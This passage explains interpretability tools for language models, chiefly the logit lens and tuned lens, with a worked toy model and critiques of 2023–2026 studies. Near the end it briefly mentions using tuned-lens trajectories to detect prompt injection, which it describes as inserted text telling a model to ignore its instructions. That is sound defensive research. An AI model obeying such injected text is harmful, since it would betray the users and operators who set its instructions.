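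Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, applied this geometry to steering with a linear probe. The usual method adds the probe's weight vector to the hidden state. But the probe, like a token direction, multiplies a hidden state to give a score, so its coordinates change differently from the state's under $A$, and the sum depends on the coordinate system. Their alternative, dual steering, represents the state by the average token direction under the model's predicted probabilities, which is about $(0.88, 0.12)$ in the toy model. It adds the probe's vector to this average, then finds the hidden state whose average token direction equals the result. They prove that, if a minimum exists, this state changes the predicted distribution least by KL divergence among all states with the same probe score.

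In one example, they steered Google's Gemma-3-4B towards third-person verbs after a prompt ending "to build and". Dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". During the shift, the usual method moved much of that probability to unrelated tokens such as "to". Their analysis assumes a good probe is available, so it doesn't help with finding one.

### How close predictions lie to a boundary

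Mabrok also measured how close real predictions come to a tie, using six models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families with between 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Mabrok ran them on Wikipedia passages, collected about 1,800 hidden states per layer, and calculated the margin at each position.

| Model | Median margin | Odds at the median | Positions with margin below 0.5 | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
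|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 0.487 | 1.6 to 1 | 51.2% | 0.041 | 1.484 |
| OPT-125M | 0.536 | 1.7 to 1 | 46.8% | 0.050 | 1.701 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.507 | 1.7 to 1 | 49.4% | 0.048 | 1.651 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.555 | 1.7 to 1 | 44.7% | 0.047 | 1.706 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.641 | 1.9 to 1 | 39.5% | 0.055 | 1.703 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 0.586 | 1.8 to 1 | 43.2% | 0.047 | 1.756 |

Between 40% and 51% of positions had a margin below 0.5, which means that the top token was less than 1.65 times as likely as the runner-up. The larger model in each family had the higher median margin. The 5th percentile barely changed with size, and Mabrok suggests that some positions in language are so ambiguous that no increase in capacity will resolve them. The evidence for such a broad claim is limited, since it comes from about 90 positions per model and the largest model had only 1.5 billion parameters.

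The margins are also surprisingly small. A model that gives its top token a probability of at least 90% must have a margin of at least $\log 9$, or about 2.2. By Mabrok's figures, fewer than 5% of positions in any of the models reached this level, although many tokens in ordinary text only finish a word or a stock phrase and so should be easy to predict. Mabrok's formula for the logits leaves out the final normalisation, and if the measurements did too, these are not the margins of the models' actual predictions. The margin's rank correlation with entropy was also weak, between −0.16 and −0.23, so in these data it is a poor guide to how widely the model spreads its probability.

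Mabrok's theory predicts that the share of states with a margin below a small threshold $\varepsilon$ grows in proportion to $\varepsilon$. This would be a line with a slope of 1 on a log-log plot, and the measured slopes were between 0.87 and 1.12. But almost any smooth distribution of margins with a positive, finite density near zero would also give a slope near 1, so the result is consistent with Mabrok's picture of hidden states on a smooth curved surface but is poor evidence for it.

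The shares are also fractions of the positions in a sample of text, not of the volume of space. A common kind of sentence counts many times in the sample even if its hidden states occupy a tiny area, so the shares don't establish that much of the surface lies near a boundary, as Mabrok takes them to show. A follow-up, *Geometric Properties of the Voronoi Tessellation in Latent Semantic Manifolds* (2026), accepts that the "volume" in the formula is only a normalising constant for the sampled states. A larger margin also doesn't necessarily mean that a state is further from a boundary, since longer token directions would raise the margin without moving the state.

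### Direction and length of the hidden state

*Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (Haim and McNamee, 2026) tests whether predictions depend on the direction of a hidden state, its length or both, using Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 0.3 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. For their first experiment, Haim and McNamee took 1,000 short and 1,000 long sequences from Wikipedia, all ending in a full stop. At each layer, they measured the angle and the Euclidean distance between every pair of hidden states. They compared these with a symmetric version of the KL divergence between the corresponding final predictions.

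At the final full stop, both the angle and the Euclidean distance between hidden states correlated more strongly with the difference in predictions as depth increased. At the fourth token from the end, which varies between sequences, only the angle did so. Its correlation was absent in early layers and became positive in roughly the last third, while Euclidean distance had a negative correlation or none. When the words in the sequences were shuffled, there was no consistent link between angle and prediction.

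The second experiment changed hidden states directly. It used 144 prompts of the form "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from May is", one for each combination of 12 intervals and 12 months. Haim and McNamee compared only the logits of the 12 months and took the highest as the model's answer, which was correct for 95% of prompts in Llama, 85% in Mistral and 70% in Qwen. To steer a model from one month to another, they added the difference between the two months' average hidden states to the hidden state. They then measured how much the logit gap between the new answer and the old one changed.

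Changing the starting month or the interval at its own position in the prompt worked mainly in the first two-thirds of the layers. Changing the last position, towards the average state for a different answer, worked mainly in the last third. Haim and McNamee then separated direction from length:

- In the direction-only version, they replaced a state's direction with the average direction for the target and kept its original length. At the last position this still changed the answer in late layers, while at the earlier positions it had little effect anywhere.
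- In the length-only version, they kept the direction and rescaled the state to the average length for the target. This had no effect beyond noise at any layer or position.

They found the same pattern with days of the week and hours on a clock.

Haim and McNamee offer a possible explanation. If $\hat{h}_L$ is the last hidden state scaled to length 1, they write the prediction as

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\lVert h_L \rVert \, W_U \hat{h}_L\right)$$

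In this formula, the hidden state's direction sets the relative sizes of the logits and its length multiplies them all, like an inverse temperature. This is correct for the toy model without normalisation, where doubling $(4, 2)$ to $(8, 4)$ doubles the Paris–Rome gap from 2 to 4. But the formula omits RMSNorm, which all three of Haim and McNamee's models apply before the unembedding matrix. RMSNorm turns both toy states into $(1.26, 0.63)$, with a gap of 0.63, so the length of the last hidden state can't act as a temperature in these models. Haim and McNamee mention RMSNorm only later, as a possible reason why models might come to rely on direction.

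Normalisation also explains their results better than temperature does. If length acted as an inverse temperature, rescaling a state would multiply the gap between two months, and their measure would detect the change unless the rescaling was very small. With RMSNorm, rescaling the last hidden state cannot change the predictions. This also helps explain why angle outperformed Euclidean distance in late layers. The states $(4, 2)$ and $(8, 4)$, for example, are 4.47 units apart but lead to identical predictions.

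Length can still matter in earlier layers, because later layers add their outputs to the rescaled state. Suppose we double the toy state after layer 2 from $(1, 2)$ to $(2, 4)$. Layer 3 reads a normalised copy, which is unchanged, so it still adds $(3, 0)$. The last hidden state becomes $(5, 4)$ instead of $(4, 2)$, and after RMSNorm the Paris–Rome gap falls from 0.63 to 0.22. Finding no effect in the earlier layers is therefore informative, but the test may have changed the length too little to reveal one. The prompts differed only in the interval and the month, so the average lengths for different answers were probably similar. Doubling or halving the length at each layer would be a stronger test.

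## The logit lens, which applies the output matrix to middle layers

All of a model's hidden states have the same number of coordinates, so the matrix that turns the last one into token scores can also multiply an earlier one. The logit lens does this at every layer. For one token position, the steps are:

1. Run the model on a prompt and save the hidden state $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$.
2. Apply the final normalisation $N$, which the model itself applies only to $h_L$.
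3. Multiply the result by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token.
4. Apply the softmax to turn the scores into probabilities.

In symbols,

$$z^{(\ell)} = W_U\, N(h_\ell), \qquad p^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(z^{(\ell)}\right)$$

Repeating this for every layer gives a prediction trajectory, the sequence of token distributions from the first layer to the last. In the toy model, which has no normalisation, the three hidden states give these scores:

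| Layer | Hidden state | Paris | Rome | France | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−1, 2) | −1 | 2 | 3 | France |
| 2 | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 1 | Rome |
| 3 | (4, 2) | 4 | 2 | −2 | Paris |

At the last layer, the lens uses the same formula as the model, so it must reproduce the model's real output there. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which studies why models write words that the prompt forbids, checks this on every prompt. The check would catch an error such as normalising the last state twice. Studies differ in how they handle normalisation, so their readings aren't always comparable. Barez and colleagues leave it out of their formula, while Datta and colleagues apply the normalisation layer that corresponds to the point where they take the state.

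Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, describe the lens in terms of what it omits. The real logits depend on $h_\ell$ and on everything that later layers add to it:

$$z = W_U\, N\!\left(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} (a_k + m_k)\right)$$

The logit lens computes the prediction a model would make if no later layer added anything to the residual stream, so *What do your logits know?* (2026) calls the results "pseudo-logits". When a model runs normally, later layers always add to the stream.

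### The first observations in GPT-2

The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the method in a 2020 blog post, *interpreting GPT*. The main example was a GPT-2 model with 48 layers and hidden states of 1,600 numbers, processing part of the GPT-3 paper's abstract. In the earliest layers, the top tokens were sometimes nonsense. In later layers, they tended to be words of the right part of speech or register, and then better guesses at the next token. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", for example, the lens first gave "oreceptor" and later the correct "oregressive". Later guesses weren't always better. After "model with 175", the lens gave "million" and then a comma, but the next word was "billion".

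By the middle layers, the model's final choice of token usually ranked near the top. One exception was a prompt that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma". The model correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word ranked poorly at that position until the last few layers. The information needed to copy it must have been somewhere in the network, perhaps at an earlier position, where an attention head could retrieve it later, or in the current state in a form that the lens couldn't decode.

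The post also suggested that GPT-2 discards its input almost immediately. After one layer, the lens distribution was closer to the final output than to the input token, measured by KL divergence from the final distribution. Commenters pointed out that KL divergence is not a true distance, and nostalgebraist added plots that compared each layer with the input instead. These showed a much smaller jump, so the original measure had exaggerated how completely the input disappeared. Input tokens often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands out of 50,257.

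### Measures of a prediction trajectory

Each common measure reduces a whole distribution to a single number, and each ignores something different. In the toy model, with Paris as the final token, they give:

| Measure | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of Paris | 3 | 2 (tied) | 1 | How far apart the scores are |
| Probability of Paris | 1.3% | 21.2% | 87.9% | Which tokens have the rest |
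| Entropy | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.38 | Which tokens are likely |
| KL divergence from the final distribution | 3.58 | 1.05 | 0 | Which tokens cause the difference, and whether the final answer is right |
| Paris–Rome gap | −3 | −1 | 2 | Every other token |

Entropy rises between layers 1 and 2 even though the distribution moves closer to the final one, because the layer 1 distribution is concentrated on the wrong token, France. The layerwise logit gap, $\Delta_{a,b}^{(\ell)} = z_a^{(\ell)} - z_b^{(\ell)}$, doesn't include France. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the signed margin at each layer, so the token compared with the correct one can change between layers. Here the signed margin would compare Paris with France at layer 1 and with Rome at layer 2.

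A word's rank among the predicted tokens can improve greatly while its probability stays close to zero, so rank can reveal changes that a plot of probability does not. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, the probability of the forbidden word stayed close to zero through layers 0 to 21 of a 28-layer model, and the paper concludes that the model had not yet "decided" on any token. But a word could rise from 40,000th place to 20th during those layers and still have a probability too small to see on the plot.

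Another common measure is the layer after which the top token stops changing, which is layer 3 in the toy model. Belrose and colleagues call this the prediction depth. In Pythia 12B, they compared it with the training step at which the model settled on its answer to each question. When they measured depth with the logit lens, the rank correlation was between 0.28 and 0.62 on nine of 11 tasks, so questions that took longer to learn also tended to need more layers. On the other two tasks, it was −0.10 and −0.34. When the top two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny change in score can swap them in a late layer and change the prediction depth.

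In *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, Kongmanee (2025) recorded the first layer at which the correct answer was the model's top prediction and the layer from which it stayed on top. When a question came with several documents, the gap between these two layers was larger if the relevant document was in the middle of the input.

Differences between the depths at which tokens settle may be more reliable than the depths themselves. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that rare tokens settled later than common ones in five Pythia models, by 0.4 layers in the smallest model and 7.0 layers in the 1.4-billion-parameter model. With a lens fitted separately to each layer, rare tokens still settled later in all five, and the differences were between 0.73 and 1.25 times their original size.

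### Comparing gaps across layers

A layerwise gap of 2 at layer 10 and a gap of 3 at layer 11 don't show that layer 11 contributed 1, because the lens divides each hidden state by a different number. Take a model with RMSNorm and merge its gain into the token directions. If $r_\ell$ is the root mean square of the entries of $h_\ell$, then

$$\Delta_{a,b}^{(\ell)} = \frac{(w_a - w_b) \cdot h_\ell}{r_\ell}$$

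Suppose that layer $\ell+1$ adds the vector $f$ to the stream. The gap then changes by

$$\Delta_{a,b}^{(\ell+1)} - \Delta_{a,b}^{(\ell)} = \frac{(w_a - w_b)\cdot f}{r_{\ell+1}} - \Delta_{a,b}^{(\ell)}\left(1 - \frac{r_\ell}{r_{\ell+1}}\right)$$

Only the first term comes from what the layer added along the difference between the two token directions. The second comes from rescaling the existing gap.

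With RMSNorm, the toy model's Paris–Rome gaps become −1.90, −0.63 and +0.63. Layers 2 and 3 appear to contribute equally, about 1.3 each, although layer 2 added 2 in the Paris direction and layer 3 added 3. About 0.32 of layer 3's apparent contribution comes from shrinking the negative gap left by layer 2. A layer can seem to contribute when it adds nothing that separates the two tokens. For example, adding $(3, 3)$ to the state $(1, 2)$ leaves the unnormalised gap at −1 but changes the normalised gap from −0.63 to −0.22.

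*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) normalises each layer's state before decoding it and treats the change in the logit gap as that layer's marginal contribution. It uses the sign of this change to check whether the layer helps or hinders the correct answer, but rescaling can also alter that sign. With RMSNorm and no added constants, rescaling doesn't affect the sign of the gap at any single layer, because dividing by a positive number doesn't change which token is ahead.

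Skipping normalisation is a poor solution because the size of the state then affects every score. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) had this problem when measuring how far hidden states point in a "harmful" direction at each layer. Scaling the states and the direction to length 1 raised its classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 84.5 to 86.3 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. To compare layers' contributions to the final gap, analysts can instead divide every state by the last layer's $r_L$. Methods that trace the gap to single components do the same.

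### The case for reading a middle layer as a guess

People often describe the trajectory as the model changing its mind. The argument for this has two premises and a conclusion:

- Each layer refines a running guess about the next token.
- Middle hidden states use the same coordinates as the last one, so a token direction has the same meaning for them.
- The lens therefore gives the model's guess at that layer.

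Belrose and colleagues tested whether the layers of Pythia 6.9B refine a guess by comparing each layer's update with the gradient of the prediction loss, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If the layers do refine a guess, their updates should point away from the gradient. In every layer, the cosine between the update and the gradient was negative at least 95% of the time. The cosines never exceeded 0.05 in size, but this was still far more than chance would produce, because the hidden states for a whole sequence have over eight million dimensions. This is good evidence that layers tend to improve the prediction, but weaker evidence that they do nothing else, because even a cosine of 0.05 means that only 0.25% of the update's squared length lies along the gradient.

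Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, also describe a process of guessing and refining. Using a fitted lens, they found that more than 75% of the top tokens at the first layer of Pythia 6.9B were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with 33% of the final predictions. About 80% of these early top tokens changed by the last layer. They interpret these tokens as statistical guesses that the model makes before it has much context. But a lens fitted to match the final predictions would also favour common tokens whenever a state held little information about the final prediction, so the lens itself could have produced part of this pattern. Gupta and colleagues ran control tests on the lens and concluded that the results do represent the content of early layers.

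They also ran an experiment that didn't depend on a lens. They took a hidden state from a run in which the model was classifying a text as positive or negative, and inserted it into a run in which the model was answering a multiple-choice question. When they inserted it in early layers, the model still answered with a letter from A to D. In later layers, it answered "positive" or "negative". The change occurred at about the depth where the lens showed the valid options reaching the top ranks. The results support the idea that the model builds up its answer gradually, at least for this kind of task, but they don't show that every middle state contains a guess at the next token.

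### The shared-coordinates assumption

Even if layers do refine a prediction, the unembedding matrix can decode it only if it is represented in the coordinates of the last layer. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist saw no guarantee of this, since a model could in principle rotate its vectors at each layer and still compute the same outputs. The post gives two reasons why training might keep the coordinates stable: each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours spreading a change over many layers.

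Neighbouring layers seem to use similar coordinates, with small differences that accumulate across layers. When Belrose and colleagues removed single layers from Pythia 6.9B, only removing the first did serious damage, so layers must be able to work with a state from one layer earlier than usual. In Pythia 12B, however, the covariance of the hidden states (how their coordinates vary together) became less similar the further apart the layers were. It also often changed sharply at the final layer, whose coordinates the lens assumes. A few coordinates with very high variance add to the mismatch because they are unevenly distributed across layers.

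The lens also fails on some models. Belrose and colleagues found that for BLOOM 560M and OPT 125M, the top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. Weight tying can cause this, because decoding a starting vector with the embedding matrix tends to return that vector's own token. A state that still contains much of the starting vector may do the same. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21, even when the decoder included the model's last layer.

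Belrose and colleagues also measured the logit lens's bias towards particular tokens. Early predictions may be vague, but their probabilities, averaged over a large sample of text, should match those of the final layer. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two averages was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia 160M differed from those of Pythia 12B by 0.0068 bits. The researchers argue that the sequence of predictions across layers therefore can't represent rational belief updating, since anyone who knew the bias could predict which way the "beliefs" would move and bet against them.

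Part of the bias may arise because the lens sets the later updates to zero. Suppose layer 3 of the toy model added $(3, 0)$ on every prompt. The model would then always predict Paris from a state of $(1, 2)$ after layer 2, and the lens would show Rome only because it left out a constant. A biased lens can still reveal differences between prompts, but its top token is a poor guide to the model's final prediction. Lenses fitted to each layer correct for such constants and for the change in coordinates.

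*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) describes the lens as a standard tool with a well-documented failure at middle layers. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, uses only the last ten layers for this reason. It treats even those readings as a sign of what can be decoded, not as direct causal evidence.

### What training makes readable

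Some models apply the same layers several times, which makes it possible to separate a state's depth from its readability. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) studied Ouro-2.6B, which runs its 48 layers four times. Its developers trained the output at the end of every pass. The logit lens distributions at the ends of the first three passes differed from the final distribution by 1.7, 0.5 and 0.1 nats of KL divergence. One layer before the end of the last pass, the divergence was 0.8 nats, and the top token matched the final one 71% of the time.

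A state 48 layers from the output was therefore much easier to read than one a single layer away. If readability depended only on how far the computation had progressed, the later state would have been easier to read. Wang and Reid conclude that states are readable where training made them so. In an ordinary model, training directly shapes only the last state to suit the unembedding matrix, and any readability in earlier states is a by-product.

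Huginn-3.5B, another recurrent model, offers a more direct comparison because it has two possible decoders. Its input passes through two introductory blocks, then repeatedly through a cycle of four blocks called R1 to R4, and finally through two closing blocks, the coda, before the unembedding matrix. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, decoded the same hidden states $s$ in two ways. The logit lens skips the coda, while the coda lens includes it:

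$$z_{\text{logit}} = W_U\, N(s), \qquad z_{\text{coda}} = W_U\, N(C(N(s)))$$

Here $C$ is the coda. Users can choose how many cycles Huginn runs, so the coda lens after R4 gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped cycling there. Other looped models also need their closing layers run to get predictions from an earlier cycle. *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026) reruns these layers each time it computes logits from an earlier cycle, and its looped version of Qwen3 has 17 closing layers.

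Lu and colleagues gave Huginn 100 short arithmetic questions, such as "What is (9 + 8) * 2?", and ran it for 16 cycles. They counted how many of the top five tokens at each block could begin a number.

| Block | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Many numbers | Almost no numbers |
| R4 | Almost no numbers | Nearly all numbers |
| Example after R1 | "5", "3", "1", " answer", "None" | "answer", "answers", "tru", "clarification", "spa" |
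| Example after R4 | "inc", "unity", "friendships", "igne", "impulse" | "6", "5", "1", "7", "2" |

The rank of the final answer changed in the same way. With the logit lens, it became much worse at every R4 and recovered at the next block, but with the coda lens it was best at R4. The coda lens shows that information about the numbers was still present at the end of each cycle, in a form that suited the coda. A researcher using only the logit lens might have concluded that the model had lost this information. Lu and colleagues suggest that R4 may be different because its output feeds both the coda and the next cycle.

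The coda lens misses numbers after R1 that the logit lens finds, so it isn't always the better decoder. In normal use, the coda never receives R1's output. Lu and colleagues conclude that researchers have to check layer by layer whether a lens works. Most models have no second built-in decoder to use for this check.

This affected Lu and colleagues' main question, whether Huginn works through arithmetic step by step inside its hidden states. For $2 \times 3 + 1$, they expected the intermediate result, 6, to rise in the ranking before the answer, 7. On 67 questions the model answered correctly, both rose early and the answer was generally ahead. But they had chosen R3 for the logit lens and R4 for the coda lens because those combinations best matched the final prediction, and this choice might favour the answer over the intermediate result. The other blocks showed no clear sequence of steps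 either, though they say their tools could have missed a subtler one.

### Readable, believed and used

When the lens ranks a token first, one particular decoder can read that token from the hidden state. Kongmanee notes that a low score under the lens doesn't mean the answer is absent, because another decoder might find it. Huginn's R4 is a clear example.

The original logit lens post put the word "believes" in quotation marks, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the lens as revealing the model's "current belief". In Huginn, "belief" could have a literal meaning at the end of a cycle, because the model could stop there and answer. An ordinary model cannot stop and answer after a middle layer, so calling the measurement a "belief" adds only the suggestion that the model holds an opinion it could act on.

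Being able to read a token with the logit lens doesn't show that later layers use it. *PatchLens* (2026) notes this limit, which also applies to linear probes. To find out what later layers use, researchers have to change the hidden state and observe the result.

Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, applied the logit lens to a small looped model that they trained to follow a chain of relations from one entity to another. At the position where the model gives its answer, the lens recovered the correct intermediate entity on every pass. To test whether the model used this entity, they replaced the state at that position with one from a different example. The model then applied its own next relation to the other example's entity, which shows that it was using the entity the lens recovered.

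They found the opposite with the states of the relations. When they replaced a relation's state with the one it has after the model has used that relation, the model skipped the relation, and in one test the rate of correct steps fell to 9.4%. Adding a fixed vector, the same for every relation, restored the rate to 93.8%, while a random vector of equal length had no effect. Because the fixed vector can't specify which relation to apply, the replacement state must still have contained that information, in a form the model could no longer use.

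## The tuned lens and other fitted decoders

The logit lens assumes that later layers add nothing, and it reads every state in the coordinates of the last layer. Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to correct both faults. It adjusts each hidden state before applying the model's own normalisation and unembedding matrix. The adjustment is an affine map, meaning a matrix multiplication followed by the addition of a constant vector, and each layer has its own:

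$$q^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\, N(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\right)$$

The vector $b_\ell$ can approximate what later layers add on average, and the matrix $A_\ell$ can convert the coordinates of layer $\ell$ into those of the last layer. Belrose and colleagues call the pair a translator. In GPT-2 Small, a translator has about 590,000 parameters, while a new unembedding matrix has 38.6 million. Belrose and colleagues found that training a new unembedding matrix for each layer took considerably more steps than training translators and often gave worse predictions.

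### Training on the model's own output

Each translator starts with $A_\ell$ as the identity matrix and $b_\ell$ as zero, so an untrained tuned lens is the same as the logit lens. Training then reduces the average KL divergence of the lens distribution from the model's final distribution $p$:

$$\min_{A_\ell,\, b_\ell} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(p \,\|\, q^{(\ell)}\right)\right]$$

Training a tuned lens doesn't change the model's own weights. Belrose and colleagues trained theirs for 250 steps on about 65 million tokens in total, which took less than an hour on eight graphics processors. *What do your logits know?* used the same settings three years later.

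The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's output rather than the correct next token, because a decoder trained on correct tokens could learn to use information in a hidden state that later layers ignore. It could then show the right answer at that layer even when the model goes on to output a wrong one. Training on the model's output does not reward the lens for using information that the model ignores.

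The loss also determines what the lens estimates. If several texts lead to the same hidden state, the lens has to give them all the same distribution. The one that minimises the loss is the average of the model's final distributions for those texts:

$$q^{(\ell)}_t(h) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,p_t \mid h_\ell = h\,\right]$$

An ideal tuned lens would therefore show the model's average final prediction given that state, but an affine map can only approximate this average.

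### Comparison with the logit lens

Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens on GPT-NeoX-20B and on models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT, BLOOM and Pythia families. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss on the actual next tokens. The tuned lens had much lower perplexity than the logit lens in every family. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave interpretable predictions well before layer 21, the first layer where the logit lens did.

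In the same model, the tuned lens also had much less bias towards particular tokens. Training partly guarantees this, because a lens that gives each group of texts the model's average final distribution for that group must also match the model's average over all texts. Low bias therefore shows that the training worked, but it is poor evidence that the layers update a belief as a rational observer would.

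The tuned lens also improved on the logit lens for measuring prediction depth. With the tuned lens, the correlation between depth and the time a question took to learn was positive on all 11 tasks and higher than with the logit lens on eight. On the two tasks where the logit lens had given a negative correlation, the tuned lens gave 0.41 and 0.59.

Translators also worked on layers other than their own, and usually performed only slightly worse on neighbouring layers. The loss in performance was larger when the two layers' covariances were less alike (a rank correlation of −0.78), which supports the idea that coordinates drift with depth. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. On one of two test sets it did about as well as a lens trained on Vicuna, and on the other its predictions were at most 0.3 bits per byte further from the final output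 than that lens's.

The choice of lens doesn't always matter. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of when open models can explain closed ones, repeated its layer-by-layer analysis with a tuned lens on 100 prompts and found little change, though it trained the lens only once. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) used a restricted tuned lens, whose translators could rescale and shift each coordinate but not mix coordinates, and found that it made hidden states slightly less readable in four of six models. A failure of this lens is weaker evidence than a failure of the full lens, which can rotate the state, because the restricted lens would miss information stored in rotated coordinates that the full lens would detect. The paper instead treats the restricted lens's failure as stronger evidence.

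### The causal experiment

A trained decoder can rely on patterns in the hidden states that the model never uses. To test for this, Belrose and colleagues looked for the directions that most affect the tuned lens's predictions and checked whether they also affect the model's.

They erased a direction by replacing each state's component along it with the average over the dataset. The influence of a unit vector $v$ on a decoder $f$ is the average change in the output distribution:

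$$\sigma(v; f) = \mathbb{E}_h\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(f(h) \,\|\, f(r(h, v))\right)\right]$$

where $r(h, v)$ is the state after the erasure. A search found the direction with the greatest influence on the lens, then the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. The researchers then erased the same directions from the model's hidden states during a normal run and let the remaining layers finish.

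At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model was 0.89. No direction had a large influence on the lens and a small one on the model. Even the directions that hardly affected the lens changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits, so later layers use some information that the lens does not use. Part of the correlation may come from directions along which the states vary widely, since erasing these would change almost any decoder's output.

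In a second test, the researchers checked whether altering a hidden state changes the lens's predictions and the model's in the same way. At each layer of Pythia 160M, they replaced the state's components along the ten most influential directions with those from another text. They then compared the change in the lens's log-probabilities with the change in the model's. The two changes were somewhat better aligned for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer, and the alignment improved with depth.

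### A toy translator

After layer 2 of the toy model, the state is $(1, 2)$, and the logit lens gives a Paris–Rome gap of −1. Consider a translator that swaps the two coordinates and adds $(1, 0)$:

$$A_2 h_2 + b_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Reading | Paris | Rome | France | Paris–Rome gap | KL divergence from the final distribution |
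|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens, layer 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1.05 |
| Tuned lens, layer 2 | 3 | 1 | −2 | +2 | 0.002 |
| Model's final logits | 4 | 2 | −2 | +2 | 0 |

The translated state gives exactly the final gap. Nothing in the toy model swaps coordinates, and layer 3 only adds $(3, 0)$, so the translator has supplied the push towards Paris that layer 3 has yet to make. If layer 2 had instead stored the two coordinates in the opposite order from the last layer, the translator would have corrected a misreading, and the state would have favoured Paris all along. Another translator, which leaves the coordinates alone and adds $(3, 0)$, would match the final distribution perfectly. The lens's output is almost the same with both translators, so we can't use it to determine whether a translator has corrected a misreading or done a later layer's work.

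### Does the tuned lens show the model's progress?

The main objection to the tuned lens is that a map trained to predict the final output can supply what later layers usually add. Barez and colleagues warn that the learned maps may obscure intermediate steps and produce predictions that resemble the final output. They cite 2026 evidence that the tuned lens skips such steps more than the logit lens does.

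The causal experiment doesn't rule this out. Suppose a middle state represents France, and later layers convert France into Paris. A linear map could learn to send the direction for each country to the direction for its capital. The lens would then show Paris before the model had computed it. Erasing France from the state would change the lens's prediction and the model's in the same way, and the lens would pass both tests.

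The tuned lens is also inaccurate when layer 3's update differs from the usual one. Layer 3 can read from other positions in the text, so two texts with the same last-position state after layer 2 can receive different updates. Suppose layer 3 adds $(3, 0)$ in half of such texts and nothing in the other half. The model gives Paris 87.9% in the first half and 21.2% in the second, where it outputs Rome. The ideal tuned lens gives Paris the average, about 55%, in both. The logit lens would be exactly right for the second half, because layer 3 adds nothing there.

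The lens can supply only a limited amount itself, because each layer has one affine map for every text. It can't retrieve a word from earlier in the prompt or carry out a different computation for each question. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tested models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on sequences from a hidden Markov model, a random process whose correct next-token probabilities are known exactly. The tuned lens came closest to those probabilities at early to middle layers, and later layers moved the prediction slightly away from them. The objection that the lens merely anticipates the final output doesn't easily explain why its predictions were better than that output. The paper suggests that patterns learned from ordinary text may take over in the later layers.

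The paper also says the lens can't learn information beyond what the model has already computed. This is true of the model as a whole, but the lens for a single layer can learn things that layer hasn't computed, because it is trained to match the model's final output, which includes the work of every later layer.

Whether the objection matters depends on the purpose. If the goal is to forecast the output from a middle layer as accurately as possible, it makes sense to train the lens on the output, and it does no harm if the lens fills in predictable later steps. Belrose and colleagues used the lens this way to detect prompt injection, in which text inserted into a prompt tells the model to ignore its instructions. Across nine tasks with Pythia 12B, tuned-lens trajectories separated normal prompts from injected ones perfectly or almost perfectly on five. A simpler method that used a middle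 hidden state directly did at least as well on all but one task. If the goal is to learn what the model has computed by layer 10, an accurate forecast isn't enough evidence, because its accuracy could come from either the hidden state or the lens's learned map.

### Linear shortcuts between layers

Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, fitted a map to the hidden states themselves. They ran a model on 9,000 Wikipedia sentences, saved the states at one random position in each, and used linear regression to find the matrix that best predicts a later layer's state from an earlier one:

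$$\min_{A} \sum_{s} \lVert A\, h_\ell^{(s)} - h_{\ell'}^{(s)} \rVert^2$$

When a fitted decoder predicts the last layer's state, the model's output step turns that prediction into token scores. In a 48-layer GPT-2 model, the decoder's top token matched the model's final top token more often than the logit lens's did, by more than 20 percentage points at every layer up to layer 44.

Regression takes far less computing than training a tuned lens, but it minimises squared error, which counts mistakes of the same length equally in every direction. The tuned lens minimises KL divergence, which counts a mistake only if it changes the prediction. The regression maps also depended somewhat on their training text. In a 24-layer GPT-2 model, replacing maps fitted to Wikipedia with maps fitted to news sentences reduced agreement by 5.5% to 8% on average.

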